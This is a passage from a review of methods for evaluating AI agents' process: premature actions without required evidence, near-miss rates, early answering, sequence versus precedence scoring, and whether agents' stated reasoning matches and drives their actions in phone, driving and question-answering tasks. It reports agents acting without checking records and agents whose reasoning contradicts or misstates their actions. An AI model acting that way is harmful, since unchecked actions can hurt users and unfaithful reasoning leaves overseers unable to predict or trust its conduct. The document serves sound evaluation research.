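In the single-action cases, the facts justify the action, so an agent that acts too early can still do the right thing. To see what agents do without the evidence, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of these cases. They tested DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen in their own harnesses. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often but still acted in 46.5–53.5% of episodes.

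In 65 of the 66 episodes in which an agent acted, it had at some point called the tool that should have supplied the missing record. An evaluator who checked only for a call to the right tool could pass most of these episodes, so the evaluation also has to check what the tool returned.

Lin and colleagues then varied how the agents learned about the gap:

| Episodes with an action, out of 43 | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
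|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Plus a warning that missing evidence doesn't mean it is safe to act | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Relevant tool responses presented together | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Requester says the record has been checked and is fine | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The warning made little difference. Presenting the tool responses together seemed to help more, although the effect was statistically clear only for Qwen. The largest drop came when the person requesting the action vouched for the missing record. This may have drawn the agents' attention to the conflict between the claim and the tool's response rather than reassured them, but the experiment doesn't establish why they acted less. A decision not to act also wasn't necessarily a correct refusal.

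### Near misses

A near miss is a change that an agent makes in a successful attempt without first reading something that the policy required. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, adopt this idea from earlier work by Rabinovich and colleagues and compute

$$\text{near-miss rate} = \frac{\text{successful changes that lack a required earlier read}}{\text{all successful changes}},$$

where both counts include only attempts that passed the outcome score and whose task called for a change. They used it to audit a customer-service agent built on GPT-5.4. The agent ran alone, with PolicyGuard, which checks each change before it goes through, or with their own system, PolicyGuide, which tracks the agent's progress through the policy and tells it what to do next.

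| Near-miss rate | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 25.4% | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| With PolicyGuard | 32.5% | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| With PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% | 0.0% |

Even with PolicyGuide, about one in three successful retail changes lacked a required read. These figures aren't directly comparable with SafeActBench's premature-action rates, which count attempts instead of individual changes and include failed attempts.

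Much of the required evidence in telecom comes from conversation, such as whether the customer is travelling or has accepted a price, and many fixes happen on the customer's own phone. A measure based on the agent's earlier reads leaves out both, so the zeros for telecom don't mean that the agents followed the procedure.

Kang and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of telecom checks, which cover identification, diagnosis before repair, consent, the order of repairs and a final test. They applied these checks to 160 attempts per system. The agent alone passed the outcome score in 79 attempts but met every applicable check in only 28 of those. With PolicyGuide, it passed in 142 and met every check in 90. Not all of the failed checks concern missing evidence, but the results show that a near-miss rate of zero can be badly misleading.

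### Answering too early

Although an answer comes at the end of an attempt, an agent can still give it too soon. Ye, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgroTools*, measure this with 539 questions about farm images, such as how many fruits a picture shows or how much of a leaf is diseased. Each question has a reference sequence of tool calls. The researchers give a model the reference history up to some point and ask for its next move. The early-answer rate is

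$$\text{EAR} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{tool}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{tool}}} \mathbb{1}[\text{the model answers at step } i],$$

where the $N_{\text{tool}}$ steps are those at which the reference calls another tool. The table compares this rate with the models' scores on their final answers, with and without tools.

| | Early-answer rate | Score without tools | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8% | 24.5 | 62.7 |
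| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 21.0 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 2.1% | 18.9 | 48.6 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.0% | 13.9 | 1.9 |

Ye and colleagues interpret the high rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude as a tendency to stop too soon. But GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 13 models when it used the tools on its own, and far higher than it did without them, so it evidently didn't usually skip them. Its rate may be high partly because the test makes it continue from a history it didn't produce. A low rate isn't necessarily a good sign. Janus-Pro-7B never answered early, but it gave the right tool arguments only 0.2% of the time.

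A model can answer early and still have evidence for its answer. If it recognises a pest in the photograph, it has observed evidence, even if the reference procedure calls an identification tool first. The early-answer rate measures departure from the reference procedure, so it indicates missing evidence only when the remaining tool calls are necessary.

### Matching a sequence or checking what must come first

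Many evaluators compare an agent's steps with a reference sequence. *Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) does this for 248 questions about satellite data, using step-by-step solutions written by experts. One score checks whether the agent used the necessary tools in any order, and another checks whether it used them in the expert's order. A third measures how exactly its sequence of tools matches the expert's from the beginning. A fourth, stricter score also requires the agent's arguments to each tool to match.

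Matching can penalise a valid route. Suppose the reference solution to the refund task checks that C2 is a duplicate, then that it qualifies for a refund, then its amount, and then issues the refund. An agent that checks whether C2 qualifies before checking whether it is a duplicate has the same evidence when it issues the refund. But its first call differs from the reference, so it loses credit under exact matching from that call. If an action needs six independent reads, there are $6! = 720$ valid orders, and a single reference sequence contains only one of them.

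The alternative is to check only the ordering that the task requires. The three reads must come before the refund, and the notification must come after it. The reads can come in any order, and the agent can make other reads in between. SafeActBench applies this kind of check to workflows in which some actions depend on others and the rest are independent.

Feng and colleagues' results show how sequence scores and correct answers can diverge:

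| | Correct answers | Tools in any order | Tools in expert's order | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 68.7 | 57.7 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.4% | 78.3 | 62.7 | 48.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 50.6% | 71.0 | 57.6 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 65.7 | 50.8 | 46.3 |

GPT-5 gave the most correct answers, while DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest score of these four models on all three sequence measures. When the questions spelled out the steps, GPT-5 followed the expert's order more closely (61.1), but its accuracy fell to 62.4%. GPT-5 may have found other valid routes or reached some correct answers by faulty ones, and the sequence scores can't distinguish between these.

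*EO-Gym* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence on another satellite benchmark. Alongside task success, it gives a score called "Tool-any", which appears to reward using the reference tools in any order. GPT-5.1 scored 0.368 on it, the lowest of 11 models, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.664. But with three tries per task, the two models' success rates were almost the same, at 63% and 64%.

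GPT-4.1 generated the reference trajectories, which may partly explain the difference. A small model that Ma and colleagues trained on trajectories from the same process got the highest Tool-any score, 0.760. GPT-5.1 may solve the tasks differently from GPT-4.1. It also made fewer tool calls, so it may sometimes have skipped evidence. An evaluator would need precedence checks to find out whether it did.

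Sequence matching makes more sense when each step transforms the data for the next. Feng and colleagues point out that one mistaken transformation of satellite data can make the correct result almost impossible to reach. But precedence rules can also require one transformation to come before another, without fixing the order of steps that don't affect each other. Ye and colleagues instead keep only questions with a single well-defined order of tool calls, which makes matching fairer but excludes tasks that agents can solve by several routes.

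How strictly an agent's steps must be ordered depends on the task's rules. Kang and colleagues classified every requirement in their three customer-service policies. Only 2 of 43 airline requirements and 1 of 28 retail requirements depended on the result of another required step. Most of the others concerned facts that the agent could establish in any order before acting. In telecom, 27 of 50 requirements depended on an earlier step. One requires the agent to take a payment and then confirm that the bill has been paid, so a complete set of rules sometimes has to require evidence after an action as well as before it.

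Precedence checks need testing too. Lin and colleagues tested their scoring program on altered versions of valid trajectories. It accepted all 395 with an extra read and all 132 with two independent actions swapped, and it rejected all 20 with evidence about the wrong item and all 30 with out-of-date evidence. An earlier version had wrongly rejected four valid trajectories because of date-handling errors. When people reviewed 300 actions by real agents, they disagreed with the program about five.

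A precedence rule can still be too strict if it requires evidence the agent doesn't need. In one SafeActBench case, Claude submitted a compliance report, archived the receipt and created a deadline task, using the correct identifiers throughout. It failed at the last step, closing the filing, because the program hadn't credited it with reading a particular legal rule. A better way of checking order wouldn't settle whether an agent needs to read that rule before closing a filing.

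### Deciding before looking

An agent can satisfy every precedence rule and still settle on a room before opening the photograph of Room 2, which it then opens only as a formality. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) use the term "premature commitment" for settling early in a way that prevents a useful change of course. They investigated whether a model's having settled can be detected from its internal state.

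They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, which often require combining facts from several documents, ten times each. At the fourth step of each run they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that it computes internally. For each question they then averaged the similarity between every pair of runs,

$$\text{Sim} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i, h_j),$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state in run $i$ and $n$ is the number of runs. Higher similarity went with less variation in how many steps the runs took ($r = -0.35$). Two other models showed the same pattern.

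Overlap in retrieved text explains much of this association, since runs that retrieve similar documents tend to have similar hidden states and to behave similarly. This overlap predicted the variation better than the hidden states did ($r = -0.63$), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states added almost nothing to the prediction. The association was also absent on the hard questions ($r = -0.02$).

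More importantly, the signal didn't distinguish correct answers from repeated wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions that the model usually got right and 0.932 on the 21 that it usually got wrong with the same answer, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The signal detects whether behaviour is stable, and an agent can consistently reach the same wrong answer. It could still help an evaluator decide which tasks need more runs, since three partial runs were enough to predict fairly well which questions would produce variable behaviour (an AUC of 0.81).

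Mehta and Datta also told the agent partway through to commit to a strategy. Its behaviour varied 28% less than when they inserted neutral text of the same length, but accuracy was about the same (90.8% and 90.2%). With no inserted text, accuracy was 92.3%.

They never observed an agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its decision, so they can't say whether any of the settling was premature. Lin and colleagues ran a more direct, counterfactual test on 22 of their cases by altering a record so that it ruled the action out. The share of episodes in which agents acted fell by 55 to 70 percentage points, so the agents often responded to what they read. But in the shared harness, DeepSeek and GLM still acted in about a quarter of these cases.

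## Measuring whether actions follow from stated reasoning

Agent D in the hotel example wrote that Room 3 had the sea view but booked Room 2. It had looked at all three photographs before booking, so it passes the checks for evidence seeking and order, and its booking was correct. An evaluator can find the problem only by comparing the booking with what the agent wrote.

### Three links between observation and action

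An agent's stated reasoning should connect what it observed to what it did, but this can fail in three ways. The agent can misdescribe an observation, for example by writing that Room 3 faces the sea when the photograph shows a car park. It can describe the photographs correctly but draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Or it can reach a conclusion and then do something else. Agent D misdescribed the photographs and then ignored its own conclusion, and the two mistakes cancelled out.

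Reasoning-action consistency covers only whether an agent's action matches the conclusion of its stated reasoning. An evaluator can check this by reading the trajectory. Faithfulness is about whether the stated reasoning caused the action, and a single instance of reasoning followed by an action can't establish that. The evaluator has to intervene, for instance by changing the reasoning and checking whether the action changes too.

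### How to check consistency

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, give a procedure for phone agents. At step $n$ the agent writes reasoning $c_n$ and takes action $a_n$. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts the action it implies, $f(c_n)$. Comparing the two actions at every step gives

$$\text{contradiction rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(c_n) \neq a_n].$$

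Dong and colleagues go further and compare both actions with a reference action that is known to be correct:

| | Agent took the correct action | Agent took a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning implies the correct action | Consistent | Execution gap |
| Reasoning implies a wrong action | Reasoning gap | Consistent or not |

Both gaps are contradictions. In the last cell, the agent may have written that it would tap "Cancel" and then tapped it, or it may have made two unrelated mistakes, so the two gaps together give a minimum for the contradiction rate. In tests of three families of phone agents, Dong and colleagues found more execution gaps than reasoning gaps. Larger models had smaller gaps overall, but their execution gaps were still sizable. Reasoning gaps matter more for grounding because an outcome score counts these steps, like Agent D's, as correct.

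$f$ is the difficult part because the second model also sees the screenshot, which it needs to interpret reasoning such as "click the confirm button below". It might work out the correct action from the screen even when the reasoning doesn't support that action, which would hide reasoning gaps.

A rule-based program avoids this by ignoring reasoning it can't interpret. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to select training examples for phone agents. The program searches the last four sentences of the reasoning for an explicit next step and sets aside plans that are negated, ambiguous or impossible to check. The paper's consistency scores also cover only the steps the rules can judge. Anyone who reports such a score should also report how many steps it leaves out.

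Cai and colleagues found that training can increase an agent's success while making its actions less consistent with its reasoning. A model trained only on whether its actions were correct was 83.7% consistent and completed 70 of 116 tasks on AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark. After additional training that corrected its wrong actions regardless of the plan, it completed 71 tasks, but its consistency fell to 80.0%. PACT, which corrects the action only when the plan was right and keeps the model from unlearning that plan, reached 89.7% consistency and completed 80 tasks.

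A rise in consistency isn't necessarily an improvement, however. Cai and colleagues point out that a model can also become more consistent by changing its plan to justify a wrong action. They therefore record separately whether the plan was correct, whether the action was valid, and whether the action followed the plan.

### A worked driving case

In driving, the action is a planned path with a speed at every point. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s and a cyclist is about to cross its lane 18 metres ahead. The cyclist will be in the lane between seconds 2 and 3. The driving model writes "Yield to the cyclist crossing from the right" and plans this path:

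| Time | Speed | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 m/s | 0 m |
| 1 s | 9 m/s | 8.5 m |
| 2 s | 10 m/s | 18 m |
| 3 s | 11 m/s | 28.5 m |

The reasoning implies that the cyclist goes first, so the car should still be short of the 18-metre mark at second 3. In the planned path, the car accelerates throughout and reaches the mark at second 2, just as the cyclist enters the lane. The path contradicts the reasoning, so the evaluator adds one to the count.

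A program that compared only the first and last speeds would also flag a path on which the car yields. For example, the car might slow to 4 m/s over the first two seconds, hold that speed until second 3, when it has covered 16 metres, and then accelerate to 10 m/s. It has yielded, but it still ends faster than it began.

### Checking a car's reasoning as it drives

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether software could compare a driving model's stated reasoning with its planned path while the car is driving. They collected 150 pairs of reasoning and planned path from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives.

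The reasoning was first judged without looking at the path, and was rejected in 50 cases. In 43 of these, it included a claim about the scene that the images didn't support. In one example, the plan was to keep a distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane. The rejected reasoning also proposed an unsafe manoeuvre in 7 cases and was illogical in 6. The reasoning was acceptable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases, but in only 16 of 42 lane-changing cases.

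Of the 100 pairs with acceptable reasoning, 26 had a path that contradicted the reasoning. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. A contradiction is therefore a useful warning sign, although most contradictions were harmless. Even a perfect consistency check would have missed 2 of the 9 unsafe paths.

Yu and colleagues then compared three automatic checks. The first matches phrases in the reasoning to labels for the car's movements. The other two use a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to compare the reasoning with numerical data about the car's path.

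| Information about the path | Contradictions caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Movement labels | 9 | 13 |
| Coordinates and speeds | 18 | 15 |
| The same, plus position within the lane | 21 | 4 |

Measuring a car's position within its lane helps check whether it made the manoeuvre the model described, because roads bend. In one case the model wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. The road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which looks like a contradiction if the lane is ignored. Relative to the centre of its lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the model had written.

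Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second, which is too fast for most language models to check each one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took a median of 3.75 seconds per check with the lane data. A specialised model that outputs only a choice took about 0.1 seconds, but raised 22 false alarms. The 26% contradiction rate isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary driving, because Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety and one person labelled most of the pairs.

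### Agreement is necessary but not sufficient

Without Yu and colleagues' first step, a car that reported an obstacle that wasn't there and swerved around it would have counted as consistent. For this reason, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Their work concerns robots in general and uses driving as the test case.

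They divide a driving model's reasoning into a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, and check five links between the camera image, these three parts and the path. If $R(u,v)$ is 1 when part $v$ is consistent with an earlier part $u$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of links, the score for one plan is

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} R(u,v),$$

so a single broken link reduces it to 0.

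They also trained a small vision-language model, Pinocchio, to judge each link, and used its judgments as a reward when training a driving model. The table compares that driving model with one trained to minimise path error, on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Consistent plans | Trained on path error | Trained with Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|
| Image to description | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description to justification | 72.7% | 86.4% |
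| Justification to manoeuvre | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre to path | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification to path | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| Overall | 43.4% | 61.4% |

An evaluator who checked only whether the path matched the named manoeuvre would pass 73.6% of plans from the model trained on path error, but only 43.4% were consistent overall. The most common failure was at the start, where nearly half of the scene descriptions didn't match the image.

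Training with Pinocchio improved every link but increased path error by about 4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and scored the final results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates favorably. Gemini's labels matched the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the link.

Foutter and colleagues also used an image editor to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to yield to a cyclist but steered without slowing down, and the model trained on path error wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. The Pinocchio-trained model braked. Across all 66 scenes, the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded appropriately in 31.8% and its reasoning in 18.2%, but both did in only 7.6%. Foutter and colleagues describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo's joint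 rate of 4.6%, but the difference is roughly five scenes against three. When the Pinocchio-trained model's path did respond appropriately, its reasoning usually didn't account for the response.

Even a plan that passes all five checks may be unfaithful, because the model could compute the path directly from the image and produce matching reasoning alongside it. Foutter and colleagues prove only the converse, that a faithful model passes every check if each stage depends solely on the one before it and the judgments are perfect.

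That definition is very demanding. A driver can reason that they should yield and still look at the road to decide how hard to brake, and it would be odd to call that reasoning unfaithful. For most purposes, an evaluator would do better to measure how much the action depends on the reasoning than whether it depends on anything else.

### Editing the reasoning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measure that dependence. They let a model write its reasoning, edit the text, and have the model plan a path from the edited version with the same images. Since any change of wording might move the path a little, they also test a paraphrase with the same meaning. If $D$ is the average distance between two paths, the effect of edit $T$ is

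$$\Delta_T = D(\text{path}_T, \text{path}_{\text{original}}) - D(\text{path}_{\text{paraphrase}}, \text{path}_{\text{original}}).$$

They then express this as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. The table gives these shares for three models on the same set of real driving events. It also shows whether the path ended on the left or right when the model wrote that it would go that way.

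| | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path ended on the stated side | 66 of 74 | 59 of 121 | 71 of 155 |
| Effect of rewriting the decision | 10.1% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Effect of a decision from another scene | 4.3% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Effect of negating the decision | 1.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| Effect of deleting the reasoning | 25.9% | 6.8% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA is by far the most consistent, and on a second dataset it went the way it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes. But negating its stated decision hardly changed its path, and deleting the text had a much larger effect than any change to its meaning, so the path depends more on having some text in that position than on what the text says. Alpamayo-1.5 is the least consistent by this check, yet it responds most to the content of its reasoning.

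A common cause could explain AutoVLA's pattern. The model receives a driving instruction along with the images. If the instruction is to turn left, the reasoning and the path can both follow it without either depending on the other.

The direction check probably also understates Alpamayo's consistency. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended, so the trash-bin case above, in which the car nudged left on a road that bent right, would apparently count as a contradiction. Yu and colleagues judged each manoeuvre in context and found that 74 of 100 Alpamayo-1.5 paths matched the stated reasoning, but they had already removed cases with unacceptable reasoning.

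Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled in these models. For Alpamayo-1.5, that conclusion depends on what the effect of changing the reasoning is compared with. Blanking every camera is a drastic intervention, so even a fifth of its effect can be large. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane.

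Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a similar split in other models. ORION had the highest agreement between its reasoning and its actions, but interventions showed that the reasoning had no causal role. Alpamayo 1.5 had lower agreement, but its reasoning strongly influenced its actions. Two groups have therefore found that driving models can rank in opposite orders on consistency and faithfulness.

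Manalu and colleagues also tested the link from observation to reasoning, by erasing an object that the model had cited and running the model again. In its new reasoning, the model never treated the erased object as present, which is good evidence that this link held. But the path didn't always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same.

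### Evidence perceived but not used

Agents that answer questions can also describe an image correctly and then disregard the description. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this process failure and distinguishes it from perceptual failure, in which the model never picks up the evidence. Part of the paper's work on the benchmark VPAC-Bench uses 457 questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs that contain several cars. A correct response lists the possibilities or asks which car the user means.

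| Correct responses | Question only | List the candidates first | Candidates marked in the image | Marked, then inspect, judge and decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 45.1% | 0.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5% | 44.7% | 9.8% | 91.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0% | 37.0% | 5.0% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |

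Marking the cars hardly helped four of the five models. Those four reached 87–91% when told to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fit, and then decide. Gemini did as well just by listing the candidates. All five still answered at least 99% of questions correctly when there was only one candidate, so they hadn't simply become less likely to commit to an answer.

Part of this gain may come from explaining what counts as a good answer. Someone who asks about "the car" usually has one car in mind, and a model that picks the most prominent one is following a normal convention. The second column is better evidence of process failure, because GPT-5.4-mini still committed to a single answer 54.7% of the time when told to list the candidates first.

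The structured prompt also does not help every model. When Dai and colleagues applied a similar structure to questions about spatial relations, it improved Gemini's accuracy by 43 percentage points but left the other models' accuracy unchanged or slightly lower.

In *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents play characters in 240 scenes based on the sitcom *Friends*. The benchmark, AgentViSS, measures how well they adjust to the other characters' words and visible feelings. Seven models averaged 31.21 out of 100 on this measure when they received the images directly, and 49.60 when they first described the faces and postures in words. On the other three kinds of task, scores differed by less than two points between the two conditions.

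Wan and colleagues rated four models' descriptions by hand, from 1 to 3, to find out whether the models had failed to see the cues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote nearly perfect descriptions (2.94) and gained 37.65 points from writing them. Qwen3.5-9B wrote the weakest (2.09) and gained only 6.45. Claude could evidently read the faces but made little use of them until it described them, while Qwen's problem was at least partly perception. The gains are based on scores from model judges that read the agents' private thoughts as well as their dialogue, so describing a face may also have made an agent's adjustments easier for the judges to notice.

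Some agents mark up an image as they reason, for instance by highlighting an object or adding a line to a diagram. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan et al., 2026) measures whether the later reasoning uses the resulting picture, which it calls "feedback uptake". A model judge picks the most important drawing step in each attempt and scores its uptake as 0, 0.5 or 1.

| | Feedback uptake | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
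| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.871 | 35.7% |
| GPT-o3 | 0.830 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.772 | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.694 | 56.2% |

The models' ranking by uptake is the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. One reason may be that the software often drew the picture badly, averaging only about 0.6 for drawing accuracy, so a model that relied on the picture could be relying on a mistake.

Uptake measures consistency, since the judge only reads the trajectory. Yan and colleagues therefore tested whether answers depended on the pictures by replacing them with misleading ones. If uptake reflects real use, accuracy should fall most in attempts with high uptake. It did in questions about three-dimensional scenes, where it fell by 3.5 points at an uptake of 0, 10.3 at 0.5 and 15.5 at 1. The relationship was weak or irregular for flat diagrams and real-world photographs. Two people who reviewed 240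 attempts found 95% of the uptake scores at least partly reasonable, so the judge usually recognises reasoning that refers to the picture. But such references are good evidence of dependence only in the three-dimensional scenes.

### Calling a source useless and searching on

Some contradictions build up over several steps. Searching again after one useless result is sensible, but an agent that has called five results in a row useless has a good reason to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested for such contradictions with a search tool that could be made to return text about unrelated topics. After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether it was useful in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next.

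The agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when forced to answer at that point.

The agents might have believed that more searching would help, so the researchers also asked them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. Misplaced optimism therefore can't fully explain why these two models kept searching.

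Counting how often agents stop after a long run of useless results would be misleading, because long runs come late and an agent may simply be running out of steps. The study instead compares decisions at the same step:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results judged useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest judged useless, an earlier one useful}).$$

An agent that stops because useless results have accumulated has a positive $\Delta$, and one that stops based only on how long it has run has a $\Delta$ of zero. The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. Showing three of them a running count of their own judgments didn't help (−0.24 to −0.14). Of the unaided agents, only Claude Sonnet 5 showed signs of stopping because of the evidence.

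When the harness forced agents to answer after five useless results in a row, average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule makes the agents' behaviour consistent with their judgments, but it doesn't ground their answers. If the source has failed from the start, a correct answer has to come from memory or a guess, so some of the added successes are ungrounded.

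### Is the reasoning written to fit the action?

A sceptic could say that all these checks take the reasoning too seriously. An agent that always books the second room might write "Room 2 faces the sea" because it is about to book Room 2. Its reasoning would then precede the booking and agree with it without explaining why the agent chose that room.

If an agent's stated reasoning generally had no effect on its actions, replacing the reasoning would leave the action unchanged. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent received the prompt from one decision and the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. With 90% of the transplanted reasoning in place, the agent preferred the action that reasoning had originally led to in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs. In control pairs, where both decisions had led to the same action, the figure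 was 98.5%. When the two conflicted, the transplanted reasoning usually influenced the agent's preferred action more than the prompt did.

Reasoning can also lead an agent to take an action it otherwise wouldn't. In one test in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a file had been locked or unlocked once since the agent first read about it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 cases where it was now locked and 4 where it was now unlocked. After reasoning, it moved the file in 4 cases where it was locked and 37 where it was unlocked.

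The objection therefore doesn't hold in general, but it fits some models well, including AutoVLA and ORION. A subtler version also remains possible. In the transplant experiment, the first 10% of the reasoning shifted the agent's preference about as much as the first 90% did. One explanation is that the opening words already reveal the choice and the rest elaborates on it. The agent's action could then follow from its reasoning even though it had picked the conclusion out of habit. Editing the text can't rule this out, because it doesn't test how the agent got from the observation to the text.

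### What a high consistency score is worth

A low score is enough to show a problem, because when reasoning and action disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the reasoning doesn't predict what the agent will do. A high score means that mistakes like Agent D's are unlikely and that someone who reads the reasoning before the agent acts can usually predict the action. But it doesn't show that the reasoning describes the evidence correctly or that the agent relied on the reasoning. The score is also easy to inflate, since an agent that writes only "I will book this room" and then books it is perfectly consistent.

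Interventions can help test whether an agent's actions follow from its stated reasoning. On the hotel site, an evaluator would start by repeating the earlier counterfactual test, swapping the photographs of Rooms 2 and 3, and check whether the agent's description of the rooms changes as well as its booking. If only the booking changes, the agent is using the photographs, but its stated reasoning doesn't accurately describe how.

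The evaluator would then restore the photographs and edit the reasoning so that Room 3 has the view. An agent that relies on its reasoning should tend to book Room 3. But an agent that can still see the photographs might notice the mistake and book Room 2, which would be good judgment rather than unfaithfulness. The result is easier to interpret if the photographs are no longer in the agent's context.

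An evaluator can test whether an agent reasons from the description of the view by changing that description and letting the agent write its own conclusion. Editing the conclusion directly, such as replacing "I will book Room 2" with "I will book Room 3", is a weaker test because the agent may just copy the new words into its action. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model does this with words such as "turn right" in the text it receives.

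Each edit also needs a control that changes the wording but not the meaning. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) includes such a control and tests every attempt, whether or not the original answer was correct. Testing only successful attempts could make an agent look more faithful than it is, because attempts in which the answer didn't follow from the reasoning are more likely to have failed.

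## Scoring trajectories with rules, model judges and people

Every process measure needs a scorer that turns a trajectory into a number. For the hotel booking, the scorer has to determine whether the agent received the photograph of Room 2 before it booked the room, whether the photograph shows the sea, and whether the agent described the view accurately. A program can check the first from the log, but a person or a model has to look at the photograph to judge the other two.

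| | Rules | Model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they check well | Which records the agent opened, when, and with what permission | Whether a text or picture supports a claim | Unclear cases, and whether the required evidence is reasonable |
| Main cost | Writing and testing rules for each kind of task | Model calls for every attempt, plus human labels to test the judge | Several minutes per attempt |
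| Typical errors | Rejecting valid answers that the rules didn't anticipate | Believing the agent's account, missing visual details | Accepting a wrong result because the steps look sensible |

### What a log can settle

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a scorer that uses only rules to evaluate agents that search company records. The software drafts a "contract" from an ordinary run of the agent, and a person then corrects it. The contract specifies what the agent has to check, which records it may use and up to what date. Once the contract is corrected, the same log always gets the same score.

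GroundEval asks whether something failed to happen, whether a particular employee could have known a fact on a given date, and whether one event led to another. For the first kind of question, a correct "no" isn't enough. The agent must also have searched the places where the record would have been. The overall score is

$$S = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{trajectory}})(1-v)^2,$$

where $v$ is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke the rules on access or dates. An agent with a violation rate of one half keeps only a quarter of its score. The weights depend on the question. When the agent has to establish that something didn't happen, the answer counts for 0.3 and the trajectory for 0.7.

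Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company with 22,530 logged events. One question was whether a wiki page involving an employee named Jamie had appeared on a certain day. One had, but the agent never opened it and answered that no such page had appeared. The agent scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trajectory, which gives $0.7 \times 0.273 = 0.191$ overall. Two model judges scored the same response 0.90 and 0.85.

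Flynt uses this case to argue for replacing model judges with rules, but the judges received only the question and the agent's written answer. A judge with the log might have noticed the missing page. The answer was also wrong, so an ordinary outcome score would have caught the error. The case does show that a judge can't assess a process from the agent's own account of it. One judge praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity on that date, though the judge couldn't verify that it had.

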